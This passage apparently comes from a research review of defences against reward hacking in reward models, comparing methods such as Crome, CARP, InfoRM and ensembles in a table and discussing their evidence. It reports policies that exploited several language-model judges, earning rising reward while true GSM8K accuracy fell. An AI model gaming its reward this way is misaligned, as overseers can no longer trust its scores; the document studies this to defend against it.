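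The same limit appears when language models act as the judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics, using the judgments of several models as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while true accuracy on GSM8K fell. The policy had apparently found wrong answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

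Penalising small disagreements between reward models would also disturb training without improving the answers, because these disagreements are mostly noise. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, the disagreement between two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score on adversarial answers but only −0.05 on ordinary ones, so large disagreements are still a useful warning.

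Ensembles also multiply the compute required, although their members can share most of the network to reduce it. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need less compute. One gives a shared network several final layers. Another gives each member a small set of extra weights, which an earlier comparison found more effective against reward hacking. A third averages the weights of several trained models into one, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than with a single model. However, members that share more of the network are likely to make more similar errors.

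### How the methods compare

| Method | Main assumption | Added cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | The oracle can name causes and change them one at a time | About $120 for rewrites; 3.5 times the training data | Gains on benchmarks, best-of-N selection and DPO |
| InfoRM | The labels do not depend on spurious attributes | A small extra layer | Detects hacked answers, but one policy collapsed in mathematics |
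| CausalRM | The model can separate causes without environment labels | 5% more training time | Resists a planted phrase; better policies after PPO |
| CARP | Spurious attributes do not depend on the query | 60,000 generated answers and a small decoder | Less length bias; small gain in best-of-8 selection |
| ReCouPLe | People state their true reasons | Reasons for some or all pairs | Large gains in simulated robotics with synthetic reasons |
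| Adv-RM | A second reward model does not share the error | Reinforcement learning and a new reward model each round | Finds attacks on leading models; longer training before hacking |
| Bias discovery | The search can express the bias and the sample contains it | Explanations or feature tests, then retraining | Recovers known biases; gains on two tests of bias |
| Ensembles | The members make different errors | Several models, or parts of models | Less overoptimisation, but shared errors remain |

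*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* predates Crome. CausalRM, CARP and ReCouPLe appeared after the first Crome preprint, but their experiments do not include Crome. Lu and colleagues cite Crome but compare CARP only with an ordinary reward model and RRM. CausalRM's experiments also leave out RRM.

Crome and CARP have each been compared with RRM, but those comparisons cannot show which of the two is better. With scalar models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT, Crome led RRM by 2.0 points on RewardBench and CARP led it by 1.0. That 1-point difference could come from the studies themselves, which used different preference data and whose ordinary models differed by 4 points (79.1% in Crome's study and 83.1% in CARP's). Lu and colleagues also had to change how RRM handles ties to fit a scalar model.
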